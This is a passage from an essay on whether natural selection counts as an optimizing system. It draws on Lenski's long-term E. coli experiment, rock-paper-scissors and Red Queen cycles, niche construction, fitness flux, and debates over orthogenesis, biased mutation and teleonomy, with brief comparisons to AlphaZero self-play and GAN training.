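The approach to zero looks the same in both cases. For very small mutations, the advantage per millimetre of change is −r × x / k², which always points towards zero and does not contain c. Someone who watched the population converge couldn't tell from the direction of change whether it was heading for the best jaw size or the worst.

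On Flint's definition, both populations are optimizing systems if the configuration space includes only populations with a single jaw size. Each moves to zero from a wide range of starting sizes and returns there if something shifts it. If the configuration space also includes mixed populations, the population with narrow competition is no longer an optimizing system with zero as its target, because a few mutants are enough to move it away from zero permanently. Its target would have to be whatever mixture of sizes it ends up with.

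### Twelve flasks of bacteria

These cases are all models. The best evidence on whether real populations reach the same state despite disturbances comes from an experiment that Richard Lenski began in 1988 with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*.

In *What is adaptation by natural selection*, Lenski describes the design of the experiment he directs. He founded twelve populations, six from each of two strains that differed only by a neutral marker. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose and cannot exchange genes, so every new variant comes from mutation. Each day a researcher transfers 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium. The population then grows a hundredfold, over between six and seven generations, until the glucose runs out. The team also freezes samples at regular intervals and can revive them later.

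Freezing lets researchers measure fitness against a fixed standard, which Price found missing from Fisher's theorem. They mix an evolved population with a reference strain, let the two compete in the usual medium, and divide the evolved population's growth rate by the reference strain's. *The stagnation paradox* warns that the result is often misread. A population with higher fitness is better at displacing its ancestor, but it need not do better on its own. Early measurements found that the evolved populations produced fewer cells than the ancestor when grown separately.

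All twelve populations became fitter. According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist of the late 1990s might have expected them to reach an optimum after a few thousand generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, compared two curves that an earlier study had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. With t as the number of generations, the average fitness relative to the ancestor is either

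1 + 0.7007 × t / (t + 4,431), or (0.00515 × t + 1)^0.0950

The first curve levels off at about 1.70. The second, a power law, slows down but has no upper limit, and it passes 1.70 at around 52,000 generations.

To decide between them, the team ran more than 1,100 new competitions with nine of the populations, using samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. The curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3% over those 20,000 generations, and the power law predicted 3.9%. The actual gain was 5.1%, and the estimated fitness of each of the nine populations rose in both halves of the period.

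Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, checked whether the earlier result depended on how one measures fitness. They reanalysed the data for the first 50,000 generations, calculating fitness per generation and per daily growth cycle, and the power law fitted better on both measures. But the margin was small. For fitness per generation, the power law explained 70% of the variation and the curve with a ceiling 68%. The successful prediction of later gains is stronger evidence for the power law.

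None of this proves that fitness can increase forever. The power law predicts a fitness of only about 2.25 after a million generations, so a limit somewhat above that could not yet be detected. The experiment is still running. It had reached 75,000 generations when it moved to Texas in 2022, according to UT Austin, and *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that it is back at Michigan State University after 7,000 more.

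The lack of a plateau in fitness is a problem for a definition that requires a small target set. Flint's essay discusses a similar case, a person working to make money. He takes the target to be a high bank balance, which has no upper bound, so there is a continuous gradient and no fixed point. The bacteria could qualify in the same way, but any threshold for "high fitness" would be arbitrary, since the populations pass it and keep going. The review of the essay suggests that a graded scale is more natural than a division into target states and all others, and the bacteria's continuing gains in fitness support this.

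A population's pattern of improvement may still settle into an attractor, even while its fitness keeps changing. *Module-Selection Balance in the Evolution of Modular Organisms* models organisms whose functions improve partly independently of each other. After an initial phase, such a population reaches a balance in which the functions all improve at the same rate. The genetic changes in Lenski's populations are consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect because nobody has tracked the functions themselves over the whole experiment.

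The parallel gains are good evidence of robustness to chance differences in which mutations happen and when. They are much weaker evidence of how broad the basin is, because all twelve populations started from almost the same genome in the same medium.

### Citrate and the tape of life

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that replaying the tape of life from an early point would produce a quite different outcome. His best-known opponent, Simon Conway Morris, pointed to convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, as octopuses and vertebrates did with camera-like eyes. In terms of attractors, Conway Morris believes that evolution has a few large basins, while Gould believed that it has many small ones.

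Lenski's populations give some support to both. Beneficial mutations occurred in many of the same genes across populations, although the exact DNA changes were rarely identical. Fitness rose in every population but did not converge on a single value. Lenski and colleagues found that a typical pair of populations still differed by several per cent after 60,000 generations. The three fittest of the nine populations had evolved mutation rates about a hundred times higher than normal. The least fit population was also the slowest to improve. If it were merely behind the others on the way to the same peak, one would expect it to improve fastest. The team suspects that it has moved into a region of genetic possibilities with less room for improvement.

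The largest difference is in the use of citrate, which is in the medium for chemical reasons and not as food. The ancestor could not eat citrate under the conditions of the experiment, and only one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to do so. The team left this population out of the fitness comparison because its success now depends strongly on how many cells are present and of which types, so the standard competition is no longer a suitable measure.

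This mutation also makes it harder to judge whether natural selection is retargetable. A mutation in a single cell is a microscopic change, yet it sent the whole population in a new direction. That counts as retargeting if mutations are disturbances from outside the system, but not if they are part of how it normally works. The second view seems more natural, because selection soon stops producing new adaptations without mutations. On that view, citrate use was one of the states the system could reach.

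The frozen samples allowed a small-scale version of Gould's thought experiment. Zachary Blount, Lenski and a colleague revived bacteria from different points in the history of the citrate-eating population and let them evolve again. If the ability required only one very rare mutation, replays from early samples should have produced it as often as replays from late ones. In their 2008 results, the ability reappeared in only a few replays, none of which started from an early sample. They concluded that the population had first acquired at least one other mutation that made the final step possible.

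Critics dispute how much this shows about evolution in general. Taylor's *Similar Data, Different Conclusions* reports on later experiments in which bacteria began to use citrate sooner, and calls the resulting debate "more about semantics than science". Minnich and Hovde object in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* that Lenski's strain lacks a working copy of a key gene. They think if he had used the other common laboratory strain, K12, all twelve populations would probably have started eating citrate quickly.

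If they are right, citrate use is a weaker example of historical accident than it first appeared. Citrate use would still depend on the starting point, because two strains of the same species in the same medium would lie in different basins, or at least at very different distances from the same target.

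## Coevolution, cycles and niche construction

Lenski's bacteria get the same medium every day, so selection favors roughly the same traits throughout. Few organisms live in such constant conditions, because much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms, which also evolve. When a population's own evolution changes which variants do well, selection can bring the population back to where it started.

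### A population that goes in circles

The simplest model of this is the children's game of rock-paper-scissors, played by organisms that inherit their move. Toupo and Strogatz (2015), in *Nonlinear Dynamics of the Rock-Paper-Scissors Game with Mutations*, begin with a zero-sum version, in which the winner of an encounter gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. Let x, y and z be the shares of rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats scissors and loses to paper, so its average score is z − y. Paper's is x − z and scissors' is y − x. The population's average score is always zero, because every point that one organism gains, another loses. The replicator dynamics then give

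rate of change of x = x(z − y)

rate of change of y = y(x − z)

rate of change of z = z(y − x)

The proportional growth rate of the product xyz is the sum of the three shares' proportional growth rates, (z − y) + (x − z) + (y − x) = 0, so the product never changes.

If the population starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, the product of the shares is 0.024, and the population must stay on the closed loop of mixtures with that product. Paper spreads at the expense of rock, then scissors at the expense of paper, then rock at the expense of scissors. Each share swings between 60% and about 13%, and the population returns exactly to its starting point. No score that depends only on the population's make-up can keep rising around the loop, because the score must return to its starting value when the make-up does.

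This perfect loop requires an exact balance between wins and losses. If the loser's score is −(1 + ε), the proportional growth rate of the product becomes

−ε × [1 − 3(xy + yz + zx)]

The bracket is positive unless all three types are equally common. If ε is positive, so that a loss lowers the score by more than a win raises it, the product shrinks towards zero, and each type in turn almost takes over before almost dying out. If ε is negative, the product grows until the shares are equal. The product also shrinks in the zero-sum game if generations are separate. If each organism leaves 1 offspring plus its score, the 60/20/20 population becomes 60/28/12, and the product falls from 0.024 to about 0.020.

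In these unbalanced cases, selection changes the product in only one direction, so the product behaves mathematically like an objective. But such a quantity need not be good for any organism. When the product is shrinking, it measures little more than how close the population is to losing a type.

### Can a cycle be a target?

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* is inconsistent about cycles. He denies that a satellite is an optimizing system, but later gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a limit cycle, a loop of states that all belong to the target.

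He was right the first time, at least about an idealised satellite. A limit cycle draws in a system from nearby states, but a push moves the satellite to a neighbouring orbit, where it stays. The same is true of the zero-sum game. If a flood changes the mixture from 60/20/20 to 50/25/25, the product rises to about 0.031 and the population stays on a smaller loop. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) cites a theorem that rules out limit cycles in the replicator equations for three types, whatever the payoffs, so no single loop can be the target of such a population.

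Mutation changes this. Toupo and Strogatz let the types mutate into one another and found stable limit cycles for every pattern of mutation they examined, even at very low rates. Suppose ε is 0.18 and each type mutates into each of the others at the same rate. If that rate is below 0.01, there is a limit cycle that a population can spiral into from inside or outside, but above 0.01 the population settles at equal shares.

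Flint does not discuss this case, but a population with a limit cycle meets his definition. The cycle is a tiny part of the space of possible mixtures, and the population returns to it after a disturbance. An optimizing system in his sense therefore need not settle in a single state. One could tighten the definition to require this, but it would then exclude a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 and 20 degrees by switching the heating on and off.

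### The side-blotched lizard

Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported the best-known natural example in 1996. From 1990 to 1995 they studied side-blotched lizards on a 250-metre sandstone outcrop in California, and *An introduction to evolutionary game theory* (Hilbe, 2025) reproduces their field data. Males come in three types. Orange-throated males are very aggressive and defend large territories, and blue-throated males defend smaller ones. Yellow-throated males look like females, defend no territory and mate by stealth.

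Blue was common in 1991, orange in 1992, yellow in 1993 and 1994, and blue again by 1995. To see whether competition explained this, Sinervo and Lively estimated each male's fitness from the number of females whose home ranges overlapped with his. For each orange neighbour in 1992, a blue male had exclusive access to 0.11 fewer females, while a yellow male's share of females that ranged over several territories rose by 0.54. Blue males gained a share of 0.25 females for each yellow neighbour.

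A single cycle is little evidence that the cycling will last. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity*, Friedman, Magnani and colleagues (2017) followed the same population until 2013, along with three others they had founded with different mixtures of colours. They estimated the payoffs from changes in the frequencies. Orange still did best against blue, blue against yellow and yellow against orange, but each colour also did worst when it was common, which gives rare colours an advantage and stabilises the mixture. The estimates imply that in constant conditions the population would settle at 38% orange, 40% blue and 22% yellow within eight years, even from quite extreme mixtures. In their account, the observed oscillations of four to five years continue because summer heat and population density keep shifting the equilibrium, making it an "erratic moving target".

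The genetics are also more complicated than in the model. Researchers had assumed that three versions of one gene produced the three colours. *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game* (Corl, Guzman and colleagues, 2026) reports that orange and blue males differ genetically, but that yellow males appear to develop from the same genetic background as blue ones. If so, a shift from yellow to blue may involve little change in inherited variants, which would weaken this famous example of natural selection going in circles.

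Some strains of *E. coli* are a clearer example because the differences between them are inherited. One strain makes a toxin that kills a sensitive strain. A resistant strain outgrows the toxin producer because making the toxin slows growth, and the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth too.

### Is there anything fixed to optimise?

One writer on AI safety argued from such cycles that selection has no underlying goal. The argument uses a distinction from physics. A ball rolling slowly over hills follows their slope, so one can rank its positions by height, and it always moves to a lower one. In a theme park's "lazy river", pumps drive the water around a level loop. The water has a direction at every point, but no landscape could slope downwards that way all round the loop. Selection in rock-paper-scissors is like the lazy river. Its direction depends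 on which types are currently common, and it doesn't follow the slope of any fixed landscape.

A reader replied with the example of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess and Go by having it play against itself. Its opponent improves whenever it does, so the best way to play keeps changing. Yet almost anyone would call this training optimization, because the aim is always to win. Similarly, the aim of evolution could always be inclusive fitness, even though the traits that serve it change. AlphaZero became very strong instead of cycling through strategies, but the reader considered this an interesting finding about the program, not something self-play guarantees. The writer agreed that a similar process could get stuck in a loop on a different game, and lost much of their confidence in the original argument.

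Another reader pointed to generative adversarial networks, in which one AI model (the generator) produces imitations of real data and another (the discriminator) learns to detect them. Sometimes the generator finds one output that fools the discriminator, the discriminator learns to reject it, and the generator switches to another, until it returns to the first.

A toy version with one adjustable number per model shows how gradient descent can do this. Suppose the generator adjusts g to make g × d smaller, while the discriminator adjusts d to make it larger. If each follows its slope, g changes at the rate −d and d changes at the rate g. The rate of change of g² + d² is −2gd + 2gd, or zero, so the pair moves in a circle. Although each model always follows the slope of its own objective, their combined motion doesn't follow the slope of any single landscape.

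These replies show that cycling does not distinguish selection from machine learning, but not that selection has an objective by which one could rank populations. "Win the game" and "leave more copies than your competitors" are fixed rules for comparing rivals that meet. In rock-paper-scissors, these comparisons do not produce a ranking, because paper displaces rock, scissors displaces paper, and rock displaces scissors. AlphaZero's later versions could beat its early ones, but a population that has gone through the whole cycle is no better than its ancestor.

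The lazy-river argument is therefore a sound objection to the claim that selection always climbs some fixed landscape. It does not apply when fitnesses are constant, because mean fitness then ranks a population's successive states.

### The Red Queen

A population can also evolve without gaining an advantage because another species evolves in ways that offset its gains. In 1973 the palaeontologist Leigh Van Valen argued from the fossil record that, within a group of related organisms, a lineage's risk of extinction does not depend on how long it has existed. If species steadily became better adapted to their surroundings, one might expect older lineages to be safer. Van Valen proposed that this doesn't happen because each species' surroundings consist largely of other species, whose improvements cancel its own. He named the hypothesis after the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*,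 who tells Alice that it takes all the running she can do to stay in the same place.

Biologists now also use the name for a more specific process in hosts and parasites. *Uncovering the Genomic Basis of Infection Through Co-genomic Sequencing* describes models in which each parasite genotype can infect only certain host genotypes. Parasites that can infect the most common hosts do well, which makes those hosts rarer. Another host type then becomes common, and the parasites that can infect it do well in turn.

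This differs from an arms race, in which parasites become better at infecting all hosts. Researchers can tell the two apart by exposing hosts to parasites from different times. Suppose there are two host types, A and B, each infected only by its matching parasite, and 80% of hosts are type A. If 70% of the parasites living at the same time match A, a random encounter leads to infection with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. If only 30% of parasites matched A a few years earlier, the probability for the same hosts with those earlier parasites is 38%. It is also 38% with parasites from a few years later, if the host population has shifted to type B by then and only 30% of parasites match A. In an arms race, the later parasites would be the most successful.

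Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2007 with water fleas, *Daphnia magna*, and the bacterium *Pasteuria ramosa*. The parasite castrates its host and releases spores from the corpse, and according to *A common multi-host parasite shows genetic structuring*, the spores can remain infective in lake sediment for many decades. Water fleas also leave dormant eggs there. The team hatched eggs from successive layers of a pond's sediment and exposed the animals to parasites from the same layer, an earlier one and a later one.

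Parasites infected hosts from their own layer better than parasites from the preceding layer did, which suggests that they adapted to their hosts within a few years. Yet infectivity changed little over the whole period, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts, but the harm the parasites did to their hosts increased steadily. The same pair of species can apparently cycle in one respect while changing in a consistent direction in another.

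Red Queen cycles also have demanding requirements. *Epidemiology of a Daphnia-Multiparasite System and Its Implications for the Red Queen* (Auld, Hall and Duffy, 2012) lists two: infection must depend on the exact combination of host and parasite genotypes, and it must severely reduce the host's fitness. The study found both in a North American water flea and its parasite *Pasteuria*. But a more common yeast parasite also infects this host, and resistance to one parasite was not correlated with resistance to the other. Selection by the yeast could therefore disrupt cycles between the water flea and *Pasteuria*.

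### Organisms that change their environment

Organisms also alter their physical surroundings. Beavers flood valleys, and earthworms change the soil they live in. Richard Lewontin argued in the 1980s that biologists usually treated the environment as a problem that exists independently of the organisms that have to solve it. With O for the state of the organisms and E for the state of the environment, he wrote this picture as

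rate of change of O = f(O, E)

rate of change of E = g(E)

He thought the second equation should be

rate of change of E = g(O, E)

so that each side helps to determine how the other changes. John Odling-Smee, a biologist, later called the organisms' effect on their environment niche construction.

Krakauer, in *The Evolution of Selection*, quotes Darwin and Wallace's 1858 comparison of selection to a steam engine's centrifugal governor, which corrects irregularities almost before they become evident. A governor keeps an engine at a speed someone has chosen. If the engine followed Lewontin's equations, running it would also change the chosen speed.

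Suppose that burrowing animals do best with claws 10 millimetres longer than their ancestors', and that selection closes a tenth of the gap between the average length and the best length in each generation. If the soil stays the same, the average increase approaches 10 millimetres. But if animals with longer claws compact the soil, so that each extra millimetre of average claw length raises the best length by half a millimetre, the increase approaches 20 millimetres, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 is 20. If each extra millimetre raises the best length by a full millimetre, the best length is always 10 millimetres more than the average. The claws then grow by 1 millimetre per generation until something else stops them, even though selection moves them towards the current optimum in every generation.

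An attractor definition can cover the case where the soil changes and the claws settle, because Flint's configurations would include both the soil and the claws. It is harder to say what selection is optimising the claws for, since the soil that favours a 20-millimetre increase exists only because the claws have grown.

Biologists disagree about how much niche construction adds to standard theory. Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman regard it as a distinct evolutionary process alongside natural selection. They argue that organisms change their environments systematically and pass the changed environments on to their descendants, a process they call ecological inheritance. In a 2014 exchange in *Nature*, Laland and colleagues cited niche construction as one of several reasons to extend evolutionary theory. Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues replied that biologists already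 study such feedback with existing theory, and that Darwin had done so in his last book, on earthworms.

Richard Dawkins objects that the term "niche construction" covers two different things. A beaver's dam is an adaptation, since genes for building better dams spread because of the dams' effects. But the oxygen that early bacteria released into the atmosphere was a by-product, and no gene spread because of what the oxygen would do for later organisms.

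Much of this dispute is about whether to call niche construction a separate cause of evolution. Both sides accept that organisms alter the selection pressures on themselves and their descendants, and this feedback is enough to undermine the idea of a fixed objective. In rock-paper-scissors, the current shares of the types determine every type's fitness, but when organisms leave lasting changes behind, fitness also depends on what earlier generations did. Two populations with identical genes can face different selection pressures because their ancestors treated the soil differently.

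### Fitness seascapes and fitness flux

Wright's adaptive landscape stays fixed while the population climbs it. According to *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes*, the biologist David Merrell introduced the term "fitness seascape" for a version whose heights change. Such change may be very common. In *Adaptations to fluctuating selection in Drosophila*, Mustonen and Lässig found evidence in fruit fly genomes that selection changes at almost the rate of neutral evolution (evolution without selection). Selection can also change within a single patient. In *Inferring fitness seascapes from evolutionary histories*, Gao, Lee and Barton (2025) inferred from HIV sequences that mutations that help the virus escape immune cells become less beneficial as the immune response approaches its peak.

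Even on a seascape, one quantity does tend to accumulate. Mustonen and Lässig (2010), in *Fitness flux and ubiquity of adaptive evolution*, define fitness flux as the selective effect of changes in genotype frequencies. With two variants, one multiplies each change in a variant's share by its advantage at that moment, then adds up the results:

Φ = sum of (change in share × current advantage)

Suppose a variant has an advantage of 0.1 in wet years and −0.1 in dry years. Over about eight wet generations, its share rises from 40% to 60%, which adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to Φ. Over the next eight generations, which are dry, its share falls back to 40%. This adds another 0.02, because the change and the advantage are both negative. The population is back where it started, but Φ has risen to 0.04.

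Drift and harmful mutations can make Φ fall, so the theorem is about its average over many possible histories. For a population of N organisms with one copy of each gene, it implies that

2N × average Φ ≥ change in D

where D measures how far the probabilities of the population's possible make-ups are from what mutation and drift alone would produce. When those probabilities no longer change, the right-hand side is zero, so the average flux cannot be negative. *Adaptive evolution of molecular phenotypes* (2014) adds that if the population is continually adapting to a changing environment, the average flux grows in proportion to time.

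The theorem comes from comparing each history with its reverse. In the reverse of the wet-and-dry example, the variant spreads while it is harmful and declines while it is useful. This could happen by chance in a small population, but it is much less likely than the original history. With 100 organisms, 2NΦ is 8, so the original is e⁸, or about 3,000, times as probable. The derivation needs some technical assumptions. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* lists a standard approximation that treats changes in frequency as continuous, and a condition on how the population would behave without selection.

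Fitness flux can detect adaptation that other measures miss. *Host-Pathogen Coevolution and the Emergence of Broadly Neutralizing Antibodies in Chronic Infections* considers antibodies and viruses that evolve against each other. If the average strength of antibody binding to the virus stays at zero, either selection is having no effect, or both sides are adapting quickly and cancelling each other out. Fitness flux distinguishes these two cases.

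On a fixed fitness landscape, theorists have found a quantity closer to an objective. *Evolution of molecular phenotypes under stabilizing selection* (2013) describes "free fitness", which is average fitness, scaled by population size, minus a measure of distance from neutral evolution. If the process has an equilibrium, free fitness increases until the process reaches it, much as entropy increases in a closed physical system. But free fitness describes the probabilities across many possible populations, and a single population can still drift to lower fitness.

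Fitness flux does not restore an objective on a seascape, because an objective function scores each option, while flux depends on a population's history. Two populations with the same make-up in the same environment can have accumulated different amounts of flux. Flux can also accumulate while mean fitness falls, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma when cooperators fall from half the population to a third. The share of defectors rises by a sixth while they have an advantage of 1.5 offspring, so the flux is 1/6 × 1.5 = +0.25, the same as Fisher's partial change.

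Stronger selection does not always produce more flux, either. *Absolute negative mobility in evolution* (2019) reports simulations of a small population in an environment that alternates between two states. Flux accumulated steadily, but more slowly under stronger selection.

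## Is evolution directed? Orthogenesis, teleonomy and trends

Selection depends on current conditions, which may change or even cycle. Yet over long periods, the history of life seems to have a direction. Bacteria came before animals, and some groups of mammals became much larger over millions of years. People who call evolution directed may be making any of three claims: that variation arises because it will be useful, that something inside organisms drives lineages along fixed paths, or that there are large-scale trends, such as a rise in complexity. Trends can exist even if the first two claims are false.

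### Orthogenesis

In the 1890s, the zoologist Theodor Eimer popularised the idea of an inner drive under the name "orthogenesis". He studied lizards and butterflies and thought their colour patterns changed in a regular order, for example from stripes along the body to spots and then to bands across it. He attributed this order to the way organisms grow and respond to their surroundings, not to the usefulness of the patterns.

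Henry Fairfield Osborn, a palaeontologist in New York, saw similar regularity in the fossils of titanotheres, extinct relatives of horses that looked like rhinoceroses. Early titanotheres were small and hornless, while the last ones were huge and had large horns. Horns had appeared separately in several lineages, beginning as bumps that Osborn thought were too small to be useful. He concluded that the animals' hereditary material was predisposed to produce horns. Other writers argued that an inner drive had kept enlarging the Irish elk's antlers, which could span more than three metres, until the species died out.

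Dresow and Love (2023), in *Teleonomy*, report that theories of directed evolution gained influence in the decades after Darwin's death, while confidence in natural selection declined. The philosopher Henri Bergson went further than most, attributing evolution as a whole to a vital impulse.

In 1944 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson gave an influential reply to orthogenesis as part of the modern synthesis, which combined natural selection with genetics. He described horse evolution as a tree with many branches, in which some lineages became smaller, others kept three toes, and the rate of change varied. Textbooks had shown a straight line from a small animal with several toes to the large, one-toed modern horse. Horse evolution looks like a straight line only if we trace just the ancestry of the one surviving branch.

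Where fossils do show a steady direction, selection can often explain it. If larger males win more fights, size can keep increasing as long as that remains true. The horns may not need a separate explanation, because some body parts grow faster than the body as a whole. If horn length rises with the cube of body length, selection for a body 20% longer would make the horns 73% longer (1.2 cubed is about 1.73), even if the horns had no effect on fitness. Parallel changes in separate lineages don't require an inner drive either, as Lenski's bacteria show.

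Population genetics provided a further objection. An inner drive would presumably have to work through mutations that mostly go in one direction, but mutation is usually too rare to overcome selection. Suppose one in 100,000 copies of a gene mutates to a particular version each generation, and this version lowers fitness by 1%. Its frequency will settle at about 0.00001 / 0.01, or 0.1%, where selection removes copies as fast as mutation adds them. Biased mutation can change a trait a lot only if selection is very weak or favours the same direction.

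### Do mutations arise because they are useful?

Evolution would also have a direction if useful mutations tended to occur when organisms needed them. Bacteria seemed to offer examples. When a virus attacks a culture of *E. coli*, almost all the cells die, but a few resistant ones often survive and multiply. In the early 1940s, biologists disagreed about whether contact with the virus made these cells resistant or they had been resistant already.

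Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to decide the question without observing any mutation directly. They grew many separate cultures from small numbers of bacteria, spread them on plates covered with virus and counted the resistant colonies.

If the virus caused resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of becoming resistant when it met the virus. The counts would then follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the mutations happened earlier, while the cultures were growing, the counts would vary far more, because a mutant passes on its resistance to its descendants. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, describe a culture that doubles ten times. A mutation at the start can leave 1,024 resistant cells, while one after eight doublings leaves only four.

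Each generation back from the end of growth has half as many cells, and so half the expected number of new mutants, but each mutant leaves twice as many descendants. Every generation therefore contributes equally to the average number of resistant cells. The variance, however, depends on the square of the number of descendants, so a generation's contribution to it doubles with each step back. Mutations ten generations before the end add 1,024 times as much to the variance as mutations at the end.

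In one experiment, Luria and Delbrück tested 87 whole cultures. The average number of resistant bacteria per culture was 28.6, but the variance was 6,431. Twenty-nine cultures had no resistant bacteria, while four had more than 200. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with the same average, the chance of a given culture having none would have been e^−28.6, or less than one in a trillion. To check that their counting method hadn't caused the variation, they took repeated samples from single cultures. In one test, ten samples had a mean of 16.7 and a variance of 15.

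The share of cultures with no resistant bacteria also gives an estimate of the mutation rate. If cultures average m resistance mutations each, the chance that a culture has none is e^−m. One third of the cultures had none, so m was about 1.1. Each culture ended with around 240 million bacteria, so mutations to resistance occurred a few times per billion cell divisions.

Luria and Delbrück did not claim that this held for all bacteria and viruses. Greenspan and Kukan note that about half of bacteria have CRISPR-Cas systems, which can store pieces of a virus's DNA and use them to recognise the virus later. In bacteria with a working system, exposure to a virus can cause heritable resistance to it. Luria and Delbrück were partly lucky to get such a clear answer, because the strain in their 1943 experiments had no working CRISPR-Cas system.

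### Starving bacteria

The test also could not have detected mutations that occurred in response to the virus. The virus kills sensitive cells quickly, and resistance appears only several generations after the DNA has changed, so such a mutation would come too late to save the cell.

Cairns, Overbaugh and Miller (1988), in *The origin of mutants*, therefore used a gentler form of selection. They put *E. coli* that could not digest lactose on plates where lactose was the only source of energy. The cells survived without growing, and any that regained the ability to use lactose formed colonies.

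The plates had an average of 20 colonies after two days and gained about eight more each day. When the team added the lactose one or three days late, the colonies appeared one or three days late too. As a control, they looked for mutations that made cells resistant to the amino acid valine. These mutations were of no use on the plates, and they did not accumulate. Cairns and colleagues suggested that bacteria had some way of "producing (or selectively retaining) only the most appropriate mutations".

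Later work favoured selective retention. In one proposed explanation, mutations of all kinds become more frequent in some starving cells. A cell that happens to regain the ability to use lactose grows into a colony, while cells with only useless mutations die. An observer therefore finds mostly useful mutations, although the cells also produced useless ones.

In other cases, the mutations may have happened before the bacteria reached the plate. *Gene amplification mutations originate prior to selective stress in Acinetobacter baylyi* used three methods, including a fluctuation test like Luria and Delbrück's, to study mutants of a soil bacterium. The results indicated that the mutants came from rare DNA duplications during earlier growth, rather than from starvation stress, as one theory held. None of these explanations requires a cell to work out which mutation would help it.

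### Why biased mutation is not foresight

Mutations can be random with respect to usefulness without being equally likely everywhere. In *Mutation bias reflects natural selection in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Monroe, Srikant and colleagues (2022) reported that mutations in thale cress, a small flowering plant, are rarer within genes than in the DNA around them, and especially rare in essential genes. They linked the difference to chemical marks on the DNA and on the proteins that package it. If they are right, the plant's DNA is best protected where mutations would do the most harm.

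Their evidence is disputed. According to *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria*, critics found that many of the apparent mutations were sequencing errors, although Monroe and colleagues maintain that their findings still hold. In *Population Genetic Considerations Regarding Evidence for Biased Mutation Rates in Arabidopsis thaliana*, Charlesworth and Jensen (2022) challenged a second line of evidence, based on Tajima's D, a statistic that shows whether a population has more rare variants than expected without selection. They showed that selection against harmful mutations could explain the difference in Tajima's D between genes and the surrounding DNA, even if mutation rates were the same in both.

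Even if the pattern is real, it isn't foresight, which would require today's mutations to depend on what will be useful later. Suppose two populations have the same history and live in the same conditions, but a researcher will give one of them an antibiotic next week. If mutation had foresight, resistance mutations would already be more common in that population, whereas a bias that comes from chemistry or past selection would be the same in both.

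CRISPR comes closer, since it produces heritable changes that target a particular virus. But the cell stores a piece of the virus's DNA only after the virus has arrived, and the storage system is itself a product of past selection.

A mutation bias can also favour kinds of mutation that are less likely to be beneficial. Of the twelve ways to change one DNA letter into another, four are "transitions", swaps between letters of similar chemical structure. They would make up about 33% of single-letter mutations if all changes were equally likely, but in *E. coli* they make up about 54%. *Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) describes a theoretical prediction that reversing such a bias would make a larger share of new mutations beneficial. This is expected because a population has already had more of the common kind of mutation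 and kept the useful ones, so more of the remaining useful mutations are of the rare kind.

### Teleonomy

A bacterium that stores viral DNA seems to do so for a purpose, and biologists have long argued about how to describe such behaviour. In 1958 Colin Pittendrigh proposed calling it "teleonomic". Dresow and Love explain that he wanted to distinguish this term from "teleology", explanation by goals or purposes, which he thought had brought the study of adaptation into disrepute. For example, saying that fish have swim bladders because they need to control their buoyancy can suggest that the need created the organ. Pittendrigh attributed this mistake to Aristotle, wrongly in Dresow and Love's view. He wanted biologists to be able to describe a system as directed towards an end without implying that the end had caused it.

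Dresow and Love add that evolution itself is not teleonomic on Pittendrigh's account, because he regarded goal-directedness as a feature of biological organisation, which individual organisms have and populations lack. Pittendrigh wrote that adaptations accumulate "in the hindsight, not the foresight, of natural selection".

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr made the exclusion more explicit in 1961. He held that something acts purposefully if a programme controls what it does. A bird that begins its migration acts purposefully because its genes contain a programme that selection has shaped, but evolution has no programme to guide it towards a goal set in advance. Mayr later restricted the word "teleonomic" to processes and behaviour, so it applies to a bird's migration but not to its wing. His criterion resembles the search-based definition of an optimizer in that both require something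 inside the system that specifies the goal.

The word "teleonomy" became less useful as others extended its meaning. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod applied it to anatomy as well as behaviour, while the evolutionary biologist George Williams used it for the study of what traits are for. In the 1970s, philosophers showed that some explanations by purpose are scientifically respectable. For example, we can say that wolves have long legs because long legs help to catch prey, if we mean that long legs helped earlier wolves catch prey and leave more cubs. The cause then still comes before the effect, as it does in other scientific explanations.

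Peter Corning and colleagues have recently tried to revive the term "teleonomy". *A Metric for the Entropic Purpose of a System* quotes their 2023 definition, "evolved biological purposiveness", which does not mention a programme. Corning argues that teleonomy is both a cause and a product of natural selection. For example, if the birds on an island learn to crack a hard seed, those with stronger beaks then leave more offspring, so the birds' behaviour has changed which beaks selection favours.

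Dresow and Love reply that no Darwinian would deny this, since what organisms do obviously affects whether they survive. They give more weight to the concern that simple models underestimate how much behaviour shapes evolution, as in niche construction. But they doubt that "teleonomy" helps anyone study the question, because biologists do not agree on what counts as a goal. In any case, the purposes in Corning's argument belong to organisms. A bird may be trying to crack a seed, but it doesn't follow that selection is trying to produce stronger beaks.

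*A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* raises a more basic problem with explaining all apparent purpose by selection. Selection needs variants that reproduce, and reproduction takes organised metabolic work. Selection can explain why a particular trait seems designed, but it relies on end-directed activity that must exist before selection can begin.

### Driven and passive trends

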